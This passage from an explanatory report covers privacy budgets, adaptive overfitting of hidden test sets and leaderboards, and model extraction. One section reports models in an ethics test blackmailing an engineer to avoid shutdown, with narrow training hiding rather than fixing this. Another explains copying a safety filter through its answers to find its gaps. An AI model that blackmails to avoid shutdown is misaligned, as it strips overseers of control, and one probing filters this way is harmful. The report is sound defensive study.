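| New words | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Emoji | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
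| Search suggestions (Lookup Hints) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Links into apps | 1 × 10 = 10 | not listed |
| Types of health data | not counted | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Websites that drain the battery | not counted | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Websites that play video automatically | not counted | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Total | 16 | 38 |

Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* gives higher daily ε values of 16 each for new words and automatic video, which would bring the total to 54. Even one donation at an ε of 4 offers little protection by this measure, since randomized response at that setting gives the true answer 98% of the time.

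Apple relies heavily on protections beyond the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. It says in its overview that reports carry no identifier and that it deletes them within 18 months. If Apple can't tell which reports came from the same phone, it can't average them to cancel the noise. But users have to trust Apple on this point, and local differential privacy is supposed to protect them even from a collector they don't trust.

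Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues at Imperial College London studied what an attacker could learn by linking the reports. The attacker sorts possible reports into pools, such as emoji with light or dark skin tones, and uses several noisy reports to work out which pool a user prefers, without needing to be certain about any single emoji. Brogan reports in *Privacy gaps in Apple’s data collection scheme revealed* that the researchers could infer preferred skin tones and political leanings this way.

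Apple has extended the approach to its AI features. To find popular requests for Genmoji, its AI-generated emoji, it polls randomly chosen devices on whether a particular text fragment has appeared on them, and the devices return noisy answers. Apple says hundreds of people must use a term before it becomes discoverable, but gives no ε for the method.

### Fixed noise

A device can avoid the daily loss by adding noise to the true answer once, storing the result, and permanently using it in place of the truth. Google's Chrome browser used a system of this kind, described in *RAPPOR* (2014). If the stored answer to the yes/no question above has an ε of 1, it has a 73% chance of being true, and a year of reports leaves the collector no more certain of the truth than one report would.

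If the browser sent the same noisy string every day, the string could serve as an identifier, so the browser adds a second layer of fresh noise to each report. A collector can remove this second layer by averaging many reports, but this recovers only the stored noisy answer.

Fixed noise reduces accuracy. Ten reports from one person contain the same stored error, so they are hardly more useful than one, and the collector needs more people to get a better estimate. Fixed noise also protects privacy fully only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. If an app reports a user's age in days, the value changes daily and the device adds new noise each time, but every value depends on the same date of birth. A collector who subtracts the elapsed days can average the reports and find that date.

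*Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) deals with this problem for Windows, where Microsoft collects figures such as the time people spend in each app. Because these figures change a little from day to day, the system rounds them coarsely so that small changes usually lead to the same stored answer. A large change can still lead to a different one, and the collector may notice that something has changed.

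LinkedIn lets marketers query a database about the users who engage with their content. It keeps the noise fixed, so a repeated query returns the same answer for the rest of the day. According to Desfontaines, each query has an ε of 0.15, and each analyst has a total budget of 34.9 that resets every month. Because the budget is per analyst, two analysts who share their answers have twice as much.

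### One budget for the 2020 census

A census is better suited to a fixed budget than a phone is. The US Census Bureau collects the records once a decade and can decide in advance which tables to publish and how much of the budget to give each. For 2020 it replaced its older methods with differential privacy. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) notes that the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. It did add noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts.

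For this redistricting data, the Bureau announced in June 2021 an ε of 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing, a total of 19.61. The figure of 17.14 is misleading because the Bureau chose a δ of one in ten billion, so ε has to cover extremely rare outcomes. Taken literally, it allows an output to be 28 million times as likely with one version of a record as with another. For its own accounting, the Bureau used ρ, a measure that suits bell-shaped noise and also adds up across releases. Desfontaines gives a ρ of 2.63 for the redistricting data. With this amount of noise, an attacker who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can detect a change in one person's record at most about 74% of the time. This protection is weak, but stronger than that of an ε of 3 with no δ, for which the limit is about 95%.

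The Bureau then published more tables from the same census, with further budgets. The six values of ρ that Desfontaines lists add up to about 55, or 21 times the redistricting figure. At that level, the worst-case guarantee provides almost no protection. The actual risk may be much lower, because the worst case assumes that one record affects every table as much as possible. Even with a fixed set of records and a planned release, the Bureau added to its budget as users needed more detail.

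The Bureau chose to add noise to its statistics largely because of an experiment on its own 2010 census. In 2010 it had protected people mainly by swapping some households' records between areas before publishing billions of statistics. Its researchers treated some of the published tables as equations and used optimisation software to find records that fitted them, as in the reconstruction attacks that Dinur and Nissim described. This produced a list of all 308.7 million residents with their census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. 46% of the entries matched the confidential records exactly, and 71% matched if an age could be off by a year.

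They next looked for the same people in commercial databases, which contain names and addresses. This produced 138 million apparent identifications, of which 52 million (17% of the population) were correct. *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families, cites this last number as the scale of the risk.

Critics questioned whether the matches showed any leak. Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the Bureau had not compared its results with guessing. A large block contains people of almost every age and both sexes, so an invented record often matches someone. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated such guesses and concluded that chance would explain most of the matches.

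The Bureau's researchers answered with a narrower test. Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, showed that once ages were grouped into ranges, the published tables were consistent with only one set of records in 70% of blocks, which had 97 million residents. The test focused on 3.4 million people in these blocks who were unique in their sex and age and did not belong to the block's most common racial and ethnic group. An attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, while guessing the most common group would be wrong for all of them. The criticism is persuasive against the 46% match rate but does not explain this result.

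### The 2030 census without added noise

Many data users also objected to the noise because an error of a few people, which hardly matters for a city, can badly distort the figures for a village or a small ethnic group. Political critics went further. Columbia Gorge News quotes Benjamin Osborne of the conservative policy group Center for Renewing America, who wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". Opponents also sued, and Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed their case in early 2026 and that they refiled it without the challenge to differential privacy.

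On June 4, 2026, a Department of Commerce policy gave the critics most of what they wanted. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Census Bureau to add noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead prefer coarsening (rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. Data from the 2020 census remain as they are. The Bureau plans to publish demonstration data for 2030 in mid-2027 and ask for comments.

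Michigan Public reports that John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, said the 2030 redistricting data would have to be "completely redesigned" and would lose much of its detail. The first figures support his prediction, at least for business data. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) describes a simulation in which the Bureau could release only 10% of one economic dataset without noise. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data or both.

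Coarsening makes each table less precise, but it has no equivalent of the composition rules. Rounding did not protect the four hospital patients, for example, because three rounded counts together revealed everything. The Bureau will have to compare each new table with all the earlier ones to see what they reveal together.

Withholding figures has a similar weakness. Suppose a table lists 12 farms in a county: 7 dairies, 3 orchards and a withheld number of vineyards. Anyone can subtract and find that there are 2 vineyards. As the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes, an agency that withholds one figure must therefore withhold others.

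### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can reveal a secret even when there are no two answers to subtract from each other. *Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) explains this for databases that give exact answers but refuse any question whose answer would disclose an individual's value.

Suppose a database has disclosed that three employees took a total of 15 days of sick leave, and someone then asks for the most days any one of them took. If the answer is 9, the database can give it, because the other two took 6 days between them and no individual's number is certain. If the answer is 5, the database refuses, because the answer would reveal that all three took exactly 5 days. The answer can't be below 5, and 5 is the only value that leads to a refusal. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore conclude from the refusal that each employee took 5 days.

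The remedy is for the database to decide, without looking at the secret, whether to refuse. It checks every set of values that fits its earlier answers, and refuses if the new answer would disclose someone's value in any of these cases. In the example it always refuses, because the earlier answers leave 5, 5 and 5 possible. The asker could have predicted the refusal from those answers and so learns nothing from it. Kenthapadi and colleagues call this approach simulatable, because the asker can simulate the decision. The drawback is that the database refuses many questions it could have answered safely, including this one when the real numbers are 9, 4 and 2.

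The privacy filters of Rogers and colleagues meet this condition because they decide whether to halt using only the ε values of the answers, which the analyst already knows. A safety filter may not meet it. For example, if the filter normally returns a risk score but withholds it for messages close to its decision boundary, a missing score reveals that the message is close. A fixed limit on the number of queries doesn't leak information this way, but a suspension after the second blocked message does, so the operator has to count the suspension as part of the transcript.

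### Disclosure budgets for AI agents

Privacy budgets can also run out when AI agents work on private files. Many of these agents send the files to a large model in the cloud, which plans the work, and a program on the user's computer carries it out. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the cloud model only an abstract map of the files. The map might show a high-risk login module connected to a database, but not the module's name or code.

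Such a map can still identify a file if it is detailed enough. If 50 files fit a description, a guess is right 2% of the time, but one more detail may leave only five candidates. A local program, the gatekeeper, therefore keeps a disclosure budget for each object and counts what has been disclosed to the cloud model about it over all turns. Overall exposure is measured as the loss for the most exposed object, since identifying a single file may be harmful enough. These budgets limit structural details and do not correspond to an ε.

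Yu and colleagues tested the system on 60 tasks in ten subject areas, with four cloud models as planners. No sensitive item reached the cloud, and the full set of protections reduced the system's usefulness by less than 2.2%. In these tasks, at least, the planner needed little of the detail kept on the user's computer. The result may not hold when each new task depends on details of the same few files.

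Resetting the budgets for each session would recreate Apple's problem. PlanTwin gives objects new random identifiers in each session to make it harder for the cloud model to link them, but the model might still recognise a project by its structure, and Yu and colleagues accept that they cannot entirely prevent such inferences. Few other systems address the problem. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, identifies leakage through combined answers and inference across sessions as the two least-protected risks. Of the safeguards the survey compares, only information-flow control covers both. This method attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps the label when an agent combines that data with other data, so a rule about a medical record can still apply to a summary written several sessions later.

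## Hidden test sets that are used more than once

A hidden test is a form of oversight that returns scores. A developer submits a model, the operator runs it on test items kept secret from the developer, and the score determines whether the model passes or how it ranks. Developers also use each score to decide what to try next, so after many submissions their models may suit these particular items better than the task in general. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and the field that studies it is adaptive data analysis.

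### Models chosen before and after a score

Suppose the operator draws n test items independently at random from a large population of possible questions. A model's true accuracy is the share of the whole population that it would answer correctly, and its score is the share of the n items that it answers correctly. If the developer fixed the model before seeing any scores, then by Hoeffding's inequality the score differs from the true accuracy by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2nτ²). For 10,000 items and an error of two percentage points (τ = 0.02), this bound is about 0.0007.

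This reasoning fails once the model depends on earlier scores. Suppose a developer submits 100 equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is a fair estimate on its own, but the highest is probably too high because that version's strengths happened to match the test items. If the developer then submits 100 variations of that version and again keeps the best, the new winner benefits from more of the same luck.

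Dwork and colleagues limit the damage with the counting bound. If the developer has received k bits of feedback, the chance that the next score is off by more than τ is at most

2^k × 2exp(−2nτ²).

For 10,000 items and τ = 0.02, this bound is about 0.69 after 10 bits. After 11 bits it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Each further bit requires about 870 more test items to keep the bound the same. An exact score on 10,000 items has 10,001 possible values (13.3 bits), so one earlier score is enough to make the bound exceed 1. The bound is pessimistic here because a single accuracy figure reveals little about which items the model got wrong, but many exact scores together can reveal a great deal.

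*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. It targets competitions like those on Kaggle, where participants receive the test questions without the answers and submit a list of predictions. The attacker submits random lists of yes/no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up the small advantage that each of these lists has over chance. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the combined list scores about 61%, although it would do no better than a coin toss on new questions. The inflation grows as √(k/n) for k submissions and n hidden answers. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but rounding helps only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 answers.

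### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method, Thresholdout, that reveals much less about the test items. It uses differential privacy, with each test item as a record, and works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B, and adds random noise to T.
2. The developer submits a model. If the budget has run out, the operator refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise, the operator computes the model's accuracy on the training set, which the developer also has, and on the hidden test set. He compares the difference with the noisy threshold plus a fresh noise value.
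4. If the difference is smaller, he returns the training accuracy. The developer could have computed this figure herself, so she learns only that the two accuracies roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, he returns the test accuracy with noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

The developer therefore uses up some of the budget only when a model overfits the training set. The number of models she can check may grow exponentially with n, as long as fewer than about n² of them overfit.

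Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which adds no noise. The developer learns only whether a model passes each check, and the method stops after a set number of failures. As with the filter that suspends accounts, stopping early keeps the number of possible transcripts small. If the method stops at the first failure, 1,000 checks can leak only about ten bits.

Max-information measures noisy answers and short answers on the same scale. Suppose the operator adds noise averaging one percentage point to a score on 10,000 items. Dwork and colleagues prove a formula that gives this answer an approximate max-information of at most 4.3 bits, ignoring events with a total probability of one in 100,000. After the developer receives two such scores, the chance that the next model's accuracy on the test items is off by more than two points is still at most about one in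 four. This guarantee is weak, but exact scores would provide none.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated Thresholdout on random data. The training set and the test set each had 10,000 records, and each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier in which the strongest ones voted. About 500 attributes pass such a check by luck alone. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on these data, but one with 500 attributes scored over 63% on both sets. Its test score was too high because the analyst had already used the test set to choose the attributes.

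When the analyst could consult the test set only through Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted to it, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The program used a lower threshold and a different kind of noise than the proof requires, so the experiments illustrate the idea but do not test the formal guarantee.

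### How many submissions a test can survive

Thresholdout can handle so many models because it seldom reveals anything new. An operator can handle fewer submissions if every one must receive an accurate estimate, whatever the developer does. If the operator returns exact scores, the majority-vote attack causes large errors once the number of submissions approaches n. Adding noise lets the operator answer about n² queries, though constant factors reduce that number considerably.

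*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient algorithm can give valid answers to more than about n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², so the noisy method is close to the best possible. Both results rely on a standard cryptographic assumption. The limit comes from adaptive querying, since an operator can efficiently answer exponentially many queries if the developer fixes them all in advance. The proofs also assume an attacker who already knows the true distribution of the questions and only has to learn about the sample, while real developers know much less.

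These results assume that the test items are independent, but in many tests they aren't, for example because several questions concern the same document. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies related items. It allows only "concentrated" queries, whose average on a fresh sample would almost certainly be close to the true value, so no query is misleading if chosen in advance. It proves that any method that adds independent noise to the sample average can still fail after about n adaptive queries, instead of n², and that with a suitable noise level such a method can accurately answer roughly that many.

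In one construction, the sample consists of a few distinct elements, each repeated many times. The attacker queries one group of candidate elements at a time, assigns each candidate a random value of 0 or 1, and tracks which candidate's values best fit the noisy answers. Once she has identified the elements in the sample, she can construct a query for which the sample is completely unrepresentative. More noise only delays her, and enough noise to stop her would make the answers useless. A test with 10,000 questions based on 100 templates may therefore become unreliable after far fewer queries than its size suggests.

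### The Ladder

Participants in a competition mainly want to know the best result so far, so the leaderboard doesn't need to give an accurate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm relies on this. If a submission beats the best earlier score by more than a fixed step, such as two percentage points, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Most of the random lists in the majority-vote attack then receive the same answer, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them.

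With steps of two points, a score can improve only about 50 times, and the times and sizes of these improvements are enough to reconstruct the entire transcript. By the count in the proof, recording them takes about 920 bits for 1,000 submissions and only about 1,430 for a million. Exact scores on 10,000 items would take 13,300 bits for 1,000 submissions. The operator would still need about 800,000 items to guarantee an error below four points after 1,000 submissions. The proof is useful mainly because it shows how slowly the required number of items grows with the number of submissions.

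In practice the Ladder performs much better. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets the step automatically from the statistical uncertainty of each comparison. Under the majority-vote attack with 4,000 hidden answers, its scores were off by no more than would be expected from chance, while the scores under Kaggle's method were badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle, so honest participants lost little.

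The simplest version runs a separate Ladder for each team, which creates a weakness if one person has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) bounds the number of test items needed, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt instead suggest running one Ladder for each position in the ranking, so it doesn't matter who made a submission.

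### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Developers had reused popular test sets for years without any of these protections, and the worst-case results suggest that scores on those sets should have become meaningless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two labelled image collections that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested a wide range of existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

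The drop in accuracy doesn't fit the pattern expected from overfitting. If repeated use of the test had inflated the scores, later models should have lost more, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and better models tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the early model AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost regained their original accuracy.

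Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it normally divides each test set at random. One part determines the public scores during the competition, and the other determines the final ranking, so only chance can make one part harder than the other. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions and found little overfitting, even in one with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gap between public and final accuracy was typically less than one percentage point. More sensitive statistical tests detected gaps larger than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions, but these gaps were too small to affect the main conclusions.

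A few competitions had larger gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues attribute to non-random splits or very small test sets. One test set had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so it contained much less independent information than its size implied. The researchers suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items and question whether limits on reuse make scores more reliable in ordinary work.

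Researchers have proposed several reasons why the damage is so small. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers unintentionally behave like the Ladder, because they pay attention to a score only if it clearly beats the previous best. Mania, Miller and colleagues point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred similar models therefore offer far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score.

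The worst inflation also depends on the number of possible answers per question. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that with m possible answers, it falls from about √(k/n) to about √(k/(mn)), leaving out logarithms, until a term of k/n becomes larger. For the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, this reduces the inflation by a factor of up to about 30. A safety test that classifies each response only as safe or unsafe doesn't get this reduction.

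### Leaderboards for language models

Leaderboards for language models often report results on several tasks, which weakens the comparison with the Ladder. A model that doesn't set an overall record may still be the best at coding, or the best for someone who values coding twice as much as translation, so many more submissions can produce new information. Allouah and Duchi prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) that for a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed in the worst case grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of log k, however, the number of test items needed grows as √k, as it does when the operator has to answer every query accurately.

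They also attacked stored results from four benchmarks. The attacker chose two models with different strengths and submitted thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned each question to one of the two. She then built a final router by majority vote among those that had done well. In one version, she saw a router's score only when it set a new overall record. In the other, she saw a router's results on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

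| Benchmark | Routers submitted | False winners, overall records only | False winners, results by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router ranked first on the fresh questions in any trial. Requiring a clear improvement before releasing results reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, results by task still led to a false winner in 66.8% of trials, compared with 8.4% for overall records. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development has the same effect.

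Commercial developers have reasons to look for an advantage. The popular leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks models by letting users vote between two anonymous answers to their own questions. It has no fixed list of questions to leak, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores independent, the highest score would have exceeded the true value by about two standard errors on average. Choosing one of 27 versions conveys fewer than five bits of information, so this alone is a limited form of leakage.

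Access to the users' questions and votes probably matters more. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit the number of versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

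Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a model a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tried before its lead stopped being statistically convincing. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, since near-copies offer few extra chances of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related versions have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. When they applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the lead in 391 pairs was too small to be convincing even if the company had tried only one version. The method doesn't cover versions that a company develops in response to earlier scores, which is the harder problem for a hidden test.

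Operators can also replace the questions regularly, as LiveBench does to limit contamination. If the new items are independent of the old ones, earlier scores contain no information about which new items the operator has drawn, and the count of leaked bits restarts from zero. The router attack on LiveBench used a fixed set of questions from October 2024. Regular replacement requires a steady supply of good new questions, and it prevents only overfitting to particular items.

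### Training on the kind of case in the test

A model can learn to do well on a whole category of test cases without improving in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. One of the company's tests puts a model in fictional dilemmas in which it can reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with more such data.

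But training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, brought the same improvement on the original test with only 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of about 85 million. The resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

Thresholdout and the Ladder would not have detected this problem. They keep a score accurate for the population from which the operator drew the test items, and a fresh set of similar dilemmas would probably have confirmed the low rate of misbehaviour. But Anthropic wanted to use the test to learn how the model behaves in general. Kutasov and colleagues warn that direct training of this kind makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios,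 and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

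## Copying a model through its public interface

A customer who queries a commercial model learns something about it, just as a developer who submits models to a hidden test learns something about the test items. The company keeps the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on its own servers. Customers see only the answers returned through its interface (API), but every answer depends on those parameters. Model extraction means reconstructing or imitating a model from its answers. Unlike theft from inside a data centre, it requires no access to the stored parameters. It also differs from membership inference, which looks for traces of particular training examples, because it targets the model itself.

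In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish between copying a model for accuracy, where the copy should do a certain kind of task about as well as the original, and copying it for fidelity, where the copy should give nearly the same output on every input, including those the original gets wrong. Accuracy is enough for a company that wants a cheap coding assistant, but someone who wants to get past a safety filter needs fidelity, at least near the decision boundary, because a copy that is equally good but makes different mistakes won't reveal the filter's gaps.

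### Solving for the parameters

Suppose a filter computes a risk score as a weighted sum of d features of a message, such as its length and how often it contains certain words:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

An attacker who knows the features but not the weights has d + 1 unknowns. The filter returns b for a message with every feature at zero, and w₁ + b for a message with only the first feature at 1, so subtracting gives w₁. She can find the other weights the same way, so d + 1 answers are enough to copy the filter exactly, or 101 answers for 100 features. The queries don't have to look unusual, because any 101 messages that give independent equations will work.

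Many models convert the score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This offers no protection, because an attacker can recover the score by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). Tramèr and colleagues used this equation-solving attack in a 2016 paper, which Carlini and colleagues cite as the origin of the field.

If the filter returns only "allowed" or "blocked", the attacker can start with one message of each kind and repeatedly halve the distance between them until she has precisely located a point on the boundary. Each point gives one equation, and she needs only d of them, since multiplying all the weights and b by the same positive number changes no verdict. For 100 features and a precision of 20 bits, this takes about 2,000 queries. She can't do much better, because 100 unknowns of 20 bits each contain 2,000 bits and a yes/no answer carries at most one. Hiding the score means the attack takes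 about 20 times as many queries, but 2,000 is still a small number.

Neural networks are not linear, but researchers have recovered small ones almost exactly. Most of these attacks rely on a component called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs is linear in pieces, so an attacker can measure the slope of each piece by changing the input very slightly. Carlini and colleagues explain why these attacks fail on large language models. The models take tokens as input, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts, and they contain other components that the attacks can't handle. They are also far larger than any network researchers had recovered.

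### The last layer of a language model

The final step of a language model is linear. The model first condenses the prompt into a hidden state, a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden width. It then multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In the LLaMA models, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens but the hidden width is only 4,096 to 8,192, so the 32,000 scores can't vary independently.

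A tiny model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows the effect. Suppose one prompt produces the scores (1, 0, 2, 1) and another produces (0, 1, 1, 3). Every other list of scores must then be a weighted sum of these two. If a third list begins with 2 and 1, it has to be twice the first list plus the second, which is (2, 1, 5, 5).

An attacker who doesn't know the model's width can find it by collecting lists of scores for random prompts until every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the width. Rounding errors mean that real lists are never exact sums, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the data vary in each independent direction. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the variation dropped sharply after almost exactly 2,048 directions, the model's true width. For GPT-2 Small, they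 found 757 instead of the nominal width of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation yields the last layer, W, although not in its original coordinates. If the company replaced W with W × G, for any invertible matrix G, and multiplied each hidden state by the inverse of G, every output would stay the same, so no query can reveal which version the company uses.

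Commercial interfaces did not return all the scores, but OpenAI's had two features that together made up for this. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens, which lifted them into the top five alongside the token that was originally most likely. Subtracting one of the five logarithms from another cancelled a term they all shared. After correcting for the bias, the attacker knew how far each of the four scores lay below the top one, and could repeat the process with the next four tokens.

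Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's permission to test five of its models.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

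OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the last layer only for the models with no estimate in the table, and later deleted the data. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable. Before publication, both companies changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the bias feature, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that use both the bias and the probabilities. Refusing those requests makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that one instead, and the bias required reveals the difference between the two tokens' scores. The best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the interface shows the top five probabilities.

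The experiment recovered only a small part of each model. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the last layer has about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered.

### Training a copy on the answers

Most people who copy a model don't need its parameters. They save its answers and train another model to produce similar ones, a method called distillation. This can take little data, because the model they train can usually handle language well already.

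Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied two commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that search engines can find texts with similar meanings. They collected the models' outputs for about 8.7 million texts, at an estimated cost of $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and trained BERT, an older open model, to reproduce those outputs. On searches of the collection that supplied the training texts, the copy of Cohere's model scored 71.8 out of 100, compared with 71.1 for the original, and the copy of OpenAI's model scored 68.8, compared with 71.7. On a broad set of other searches, the copies averaged about 47 and the originals nearly 53. A copy is probably most reliable on the kinds of queries its maker sent to the original.

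AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Anthropic calls the method legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but accuses three Chinese AI companies of using it on Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude serve as a reward model and let DeepSeek collect an overseer's judgments.

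The campaigns grew during the year. OODA Loop's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators linked to Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's later count of seven more campaigns by Chinese labs since February, some by the same companies.

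| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not given | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | February |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
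| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

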